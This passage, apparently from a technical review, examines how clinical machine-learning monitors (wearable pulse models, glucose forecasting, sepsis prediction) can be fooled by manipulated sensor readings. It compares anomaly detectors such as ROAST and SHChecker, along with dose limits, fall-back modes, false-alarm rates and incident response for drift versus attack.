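Quick feedback from clinicians can partly replace delayed outcomes. Noori and colleagues logged the use of a model that predicts the course of tetanus from a wearable pulse sensor, in 15 patients in Ho Chi Minh City. Clinicians commented on about a third of the 3,406 records as they came in. Alarms increased when patients got worse but stayed frequent as patients recovered, perhaps because the training data contained few recordings from recovery. This very small study is one of the few records of a wearable's model in clinical use.

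### Agreement between vital signs

A false heart rate may be believable until it is compared with the patient's breathing and oxygen level. *HealthGuard* (Newaz, Sikder and colleagues, 2019) describes an early detector based on this principle. The detector combined the vital signs from eight devices every minute and classified the result as ordinary activity, one of five illnesses or an attack. The data consisted of 17,000 ordinary records and 3,000 simulated attacks.

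The best version, a small neural network, was 91% accurate on attacks. With only four devices, its accuracy fell to 81%, while a decision tree's fell from 91% to 84%. More devices give an attacker more signals to keep consistent, but most people at home wear one or two.

The result is less convincing because the records of a single "patient" probably combined measurements from different people. The vital signs came from nine separate databases, including one of synthetic fetal heart signals. The detector relies on how one body's signals move together, and combined records can't show that.

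### ROAST: choosing whom the detector learns from

An anomaly detector learns what normal readings look like and flags readings that differ. If some patients in the training data often have a glucose of 250 mg/dL, the detector learns to accept that reading from everybody, so it misses a false 250. ROAST, a method that Elnawawy and colleagues published in 2026, trains the detector only on data from the patients least affected by a simulated attack.

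ROAST first attacks every patient's stored data and scores each moment much as Elnawawy and colleagues did in their 2025 glucose study, but it uses the change in the reading instead of the change in the forecast. It weights that change according to how strongly the vital sign is associated with the predicted outcome. A clustering program then sorts patients into two groups by how their scores vary over time, and the group with the lower typical score counts as "less vulnerable". The detector trains on that group's real readings and attacked versions of them. The attacked versions keep the detector's accepted range from becoming so narrow that it flags other patients' genuine readings.

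The researchers tried this on three datasets. Recall, the share of false readings that the detector flags, is the same quantity as sensitivity.

| Dataset and task | Less vulnerable patients | False readings | Largest gain in recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| OhioT1DM, glucose forecasting | 3 of 12 | Glucose of 125–499 mg/dL | 27.8% |
| MIMIC, prediction of death | 889 of 13,000 | Pacemaker rate of 150–200 | 89.8% |
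| PhysioNet, prediction of sepsis | 11,299 of 40,336 | Heart rate of 120–140 | 3.13% |

The main tests compared three detectors. The simplest flags a reading that lies far from its nearest neighbours in the training data. The second, a one-class support vector machine, draws a boundary around normal data. The third, MAD-GAN, is a neural network that learns how several signals change together over time. Recall rose by 16.2% on average when the attacker didn't know the forecasting model's parameters, and by 3.93% when the attacker did. These are relative gains, so a 16.2% gain would raise a recall of 60% to about 70%.

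Both averages depend heavily on a few results. The first covers nine combinations of dataset and detector, one of which gained 89.8% while the other eight averaged 7%. The second, for the better-informed attacker, combines gains of 9.90% for the nearest-neighbour detector, 1.88% for the support vector machine and nothing for MAD-GAN. Most of that gain therefore came from the nearest-neighbour detector, but its precision, the share of its alarms that were correct, fell from 60% to 39%, so most of its alarms were false.

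MAD-GAN gained no recall in the 2025 study because it already caught every false reading. Training it on 3 patients instead of 12 saved about 22 minutes on the glucose data. But simulating the attacks for the 12 patients took around five hours, so ROAST would need about 14 rounds of retraining to recover that time.

The baseline was also weak. The researchers used the same detector settings throughout to isolate the effect of the training data, and several detectors were set to treat half of that data as abnormal. A detector trained this way on only normal readings would flag about half of them, or roughly 144 a day from a CGM. A manufacturer would not ship such a detector, so the gain over a well-tuned one is unknown.

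Averaged over three datasets, four attacks and five detectors, training on the less vulnerable patients raised recall for the more vulnerable ones from 65% to 71%, close to the other group's 72%. The detectors still missed nearly three in ten false readings. Against one of the stronger attacks, ROAST did slightly worse than a detector trained on all patients' data, including attacked readings (62% compared with 65%). The records were also too short to show how well ROAST works when treatment or recovery changes a patient's readings.

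### An attacker who takes the detector into account

ROAST's simulated attacker, who doesn't know that a detector exists, looks for false readings that change the forecast, and the detector catches those that happen to look unusual. An attacker who knows about the detector can solve a different problem:

$$\max_{\delta}\; L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad A(x+\delta) \le \tau$$

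A detector triggers an alarm when a reading's anomaly score reaches a set threshold. Suppose 100 different false readings would cause a harmful dose, and the detector flags 95 of them. An attacker who picks one at random will trigger an alarm 95% of the time, but one who can check the anomaly scores first will pick one of the other five and never trigger it. High recall against random false readings therefore doesn't guarantee any protection against an attacker who can check the scores.

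Elnawawy and colleagues leave attacks that also target the detector to future work. They expect these attacks to matter most for detectors built from neural networks, because an attacker can use the gradients of both the anomaly score and the forecast. MAD-GAN, the best detector in their tests, is a neural network.

The most direct evidence comes from *Formal Threat Analysis of Machine Learning-Based Control Systems*, by Haque, Rahman and Uluagac. Their tool, SHChecker, translates a diagnostic model and its anomaly detector into mathematical conditions and adds the attacker's limits, such as changing at most four sensors by no more than 10% each. A solver then searches for false readings that change the diagnosis while the detector still accepts them. If there are none, the solver can prove that none exist for the translated model.

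In one example from an artificial dataset, an attacker tried to make a patient with high cholesterol look like one with high blood pressure. The attack still worked with a detector in place, but the attacker had to change four readings, by 2% to 8% each, instead of two. For some other patients in that dataset, changing a single sensor's reading was enough.

In a test on data from 32 surgical patients under anaesthesia, the tool altered eight readings by 2–10%, which replaced one set of alarms with another and added a false warning of low blood pressure. But making a normal patient appear short of oxygen required altering more than 20 of the 26 measurements. Hospitals can use such results to decide which sensors to protect first.

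These results assume an attacker who fully knows both models. The search took just over five minutes with 30 measurements, which is slow compared with a heartbeat but fast enough for a patient whose readings barely change. The translation simplifies some models, so finding no attack on the translated version doesn't prove that the original is safe. SHChecker can't analyse detectors that use a series of readings, which leaves MAD-GAN untested. The malware experiments described earlier suggest that an attacker facing such a detector would keep the changes small.

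### Training the model to resist small changes

Instead of filtering inputs, developers can make the model itself less sensitive to them. In adversarial training, the software finds the most damaging small change to each training example and trains the model to give the right answer anyway:

$$\min_\theta \sum_i \max_{|\delta_j| \le \varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta),\,y_i\big)$$

The toy glucose forecast from earlier shows that making a forecast less sensitive to false changes also makes it less sensitive to real ones. Its formula, $3g_{\text{now}} - 2g_{\text{before}}$, is exact when glucose changes steadily, but errors of 5 mg/dL in both readings can shift the forecast by 25. The formula $2g_{\text{now}} - g_{\text{before}}$ limits the shift to 15, but on a steady rise from 140 to 145 it forecasts 150 when glucose will reach 155. Using the latest reading alone limits the shift to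 5 but makes the forecast 10 too low for the same rise.

This training also offers little protection against a large error, because a model that did not respond to a false jump of 50 mg/dL would not respond to a real one either.

### Dose limits and fall-back modes

A limit on the dose works without detecting anything. If the pump may add at most $r$ units an hour to the patient's usual insulin for $T$ hours before the patient must confirm, the unneeded insulin can lower glucose by at most

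$$\text{fall} = r \times T \times 50 \text{ mg/dL}$$

for a patient whose glucose drops 50 mg/dL per unit. With half a unit an hour for two hours, the most is 50 mg/dL. This holds for drift, for a simple attack and for an attacker who can fool the detector, provided that the pump enforces the limit itself. The cost is slower treatment. A patient who really is at 250 mg/dL needs 2.8 units to reach 110, and would wait 5.6 hours for them at that rate.

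When a reading looks suspicious, the pump can fall back to a fixed background insulin rate that a clinician set in advance. A false reading can't change that rate, but the pump also can't reduce insulin when glucose really is falling. The patient therefore has to do finger-prick tests until the automated mode returns. An attacker could also trigger alarms to keep a patient out of automated mode.

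The patient should read the finger-prick result on the meter's own screen, because a compromised phone could alter the reading. Zorz (2026), in *If you can't patch a medical device, change everything around it*, interviews Davy Preuveneers of KU Leuven in Belgium, who wrote a 2008 paper on using phones in diabetes care. The paper assumed that the phone was a trusted device. Preuveneers would now drop that assumption because dozens of other companies' apps run on the phone.

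Little evidence exists on how well fall-back works. In ROAST's design, the patient reviews a flagged reading or the sensor repeats it, but Elnawawy and colleagues tested only the detection. They warn that a patient under time pressure may accept a believable false value. A repeated reading doesn't help if the attacker alters that one too.

### Almost every alarm is false

A CGM sends 288 readings a day. A detector with 99% specificity wrongly flags 1% of normal readings, which is about 2.9 false alarms a day. Suppose one reading in 100,000 is manipulated and the detector catches 95% of those. The share of alarms that are true is then

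$$\frac{0.95 \times 0.00001}{0.95 \times 0.00001 + 0.01 \times 0.99999} \approx \frac{1}{1{,}050}$$

In a year, the patient would get about 1,050 false alarms and one true alarm. Perfect sensitivity would improve this only to one true alarm in 1,000, so any large improvement has to come from higher specificity.

| Specificity | False alarms for one patient | True alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 2.9 a day | 1 in 1,050 |
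| 99.9% | 2 a week | 1 in 106 |
| 99.99% | 1 every 35 days | 1 in 12 |
| 99.999% | 1 every 347 days | 1 in 2 |

Precision in a laboratory test is therefore a poor guide to precision in use. MAD-GAN's precision was 99.96% in the tests where the attacker knew the forecasting model. If half the test readings were manipulated and it caught them all, it wrongly flagged about 0.04% of the normal ones. At that rate, if one reading in 100,000 were manipulated, only about one in 41 of its alarms would be correct.

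Pooling readings over time can help a great deal. Suppose the app raises an alarm only after three flagged readings in a row. If false flags are independent, three in a row happen about once in ten years. But false flags tend to cluster, because an unusual meal or a loose sensor affects the next reading too. If each false flag has a 50% chance of being followed by another, three in a row happen about every three days.

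The share of pooled alarms that are true is just as sensitive to this assumption. If manipulated readings come in runs of 20, the rate above means one attack in 19 years. About one pooled alarm in three would then be true if mistakes were independent, but only about one in 2,500 if they were clustered. Pooling also delays the alarm by ten minutes, during which a dose limit has to protect the patient, and it misses attacks that alter a single reading.

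A second sensor with its own detector could cut false alarms to one every 35 days, if the app raises an alarm only when both detectors do and their mistakes are independent. One alarm in 12 would be true, but the pair would miss about 10% of manipulated readings instead of 5%. An unusual meal could still trigger both detectors. Comparing the two glucose values avoids this problem, because a meal raises both, while a faulty or altered reading would differ from the other. The second sensor would still need its own route to the pump.

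Patients and staff won't keep investigating alarms that are nearly always false. Preuveneers similarly argues that people in hospitals work around security controls that get in their way. A manufacturer could reserve urgent alarms for large or lasting errors and use weaker signals only to prompt a finger-prick test at a convenient time.

### Responding when the cause is unknown

*Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Administration and Clinical Informatics*, a 2026 review, recommends that a hospital review, recalibrate, retrain, restrict or withdraw a failing model, depending on the risk. These steps suit drift, but some of them make matters worse if someone is altering the data.

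| | Response to drift | Response to manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Recalibrate or replace it | Stop using it and keep it for examination |
| Connections | Repair faulty ones | Disconnect the affected device |
| Records | Collect correct labels for recent data | Copy the logs before anyone resets a device |
| Model | Recalibrate or retrain it on checked data | Don't retrain; return to a version from before the attack if it has already learned from false data |
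| Other patients | Check those with the same sensor batch or software version | Check those on the same network or service |

Recalibration can hide an attack. Suppose an intruder adds 20 mg/dL to every glucose reading. The patient's finger-prick test shows 110 while the display shows 130, so the patient recalibrates the sensor to read 20 lower. The display is now correct, but it will show 90 for a true 110 when the intruder stops. The log will contain a legitimate adjustment that makes the original error harder to find. Fitting a new sensor, as described earlier, is a more informative test.

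Disconnecting a device also has drawbacks. If a monitor no longer reports to the central station, a nurse must be at the bedside, and a pump without its CGM must run in its fall-back mode.

While the cause of a suspect reading is unknown, the patient or nurse should first stop using it for treatment, take an independent measurement, and treat according to that. The next step is to copy the logs and keep the old sensor. Little is lost if the cause turns out to be drift. Noori and colleagues propose a standard record for every prediction, including the inputs, the output and the model version, which would let an investigator check what the model received. *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (2026) describes a hospital system that already keeps similar logs.

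The FAMOS platform deleted its raw monitoring data after 30 days. The researchers lost one trust's records before extracting them, so they could report the input and output checks for only one of the two trusts. A slow attack might take longer than 30 days to notice, and data from its start would already have been deleted.

Because of the adaptation dilemma, the model and any detector that updates its own baseline should stop learning at once. A short pause does little harm if the cause is drift. Kopanitsa's deterioration model lost its calibration over months, so delaying retraining by a week would hardly have mattered. A hospital that still needs the data can run the model in silent mode, which records predictions without showing them to clinicians.

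Before learning resumes, someone has to decide which data to exclude. If a finger-prick test agreed with the display on 3 March and disagreed on 10 March, the error began between those dates, and all readings after the 3 March test are suspect. With more frequent independent checks, less data would have to be excluded.
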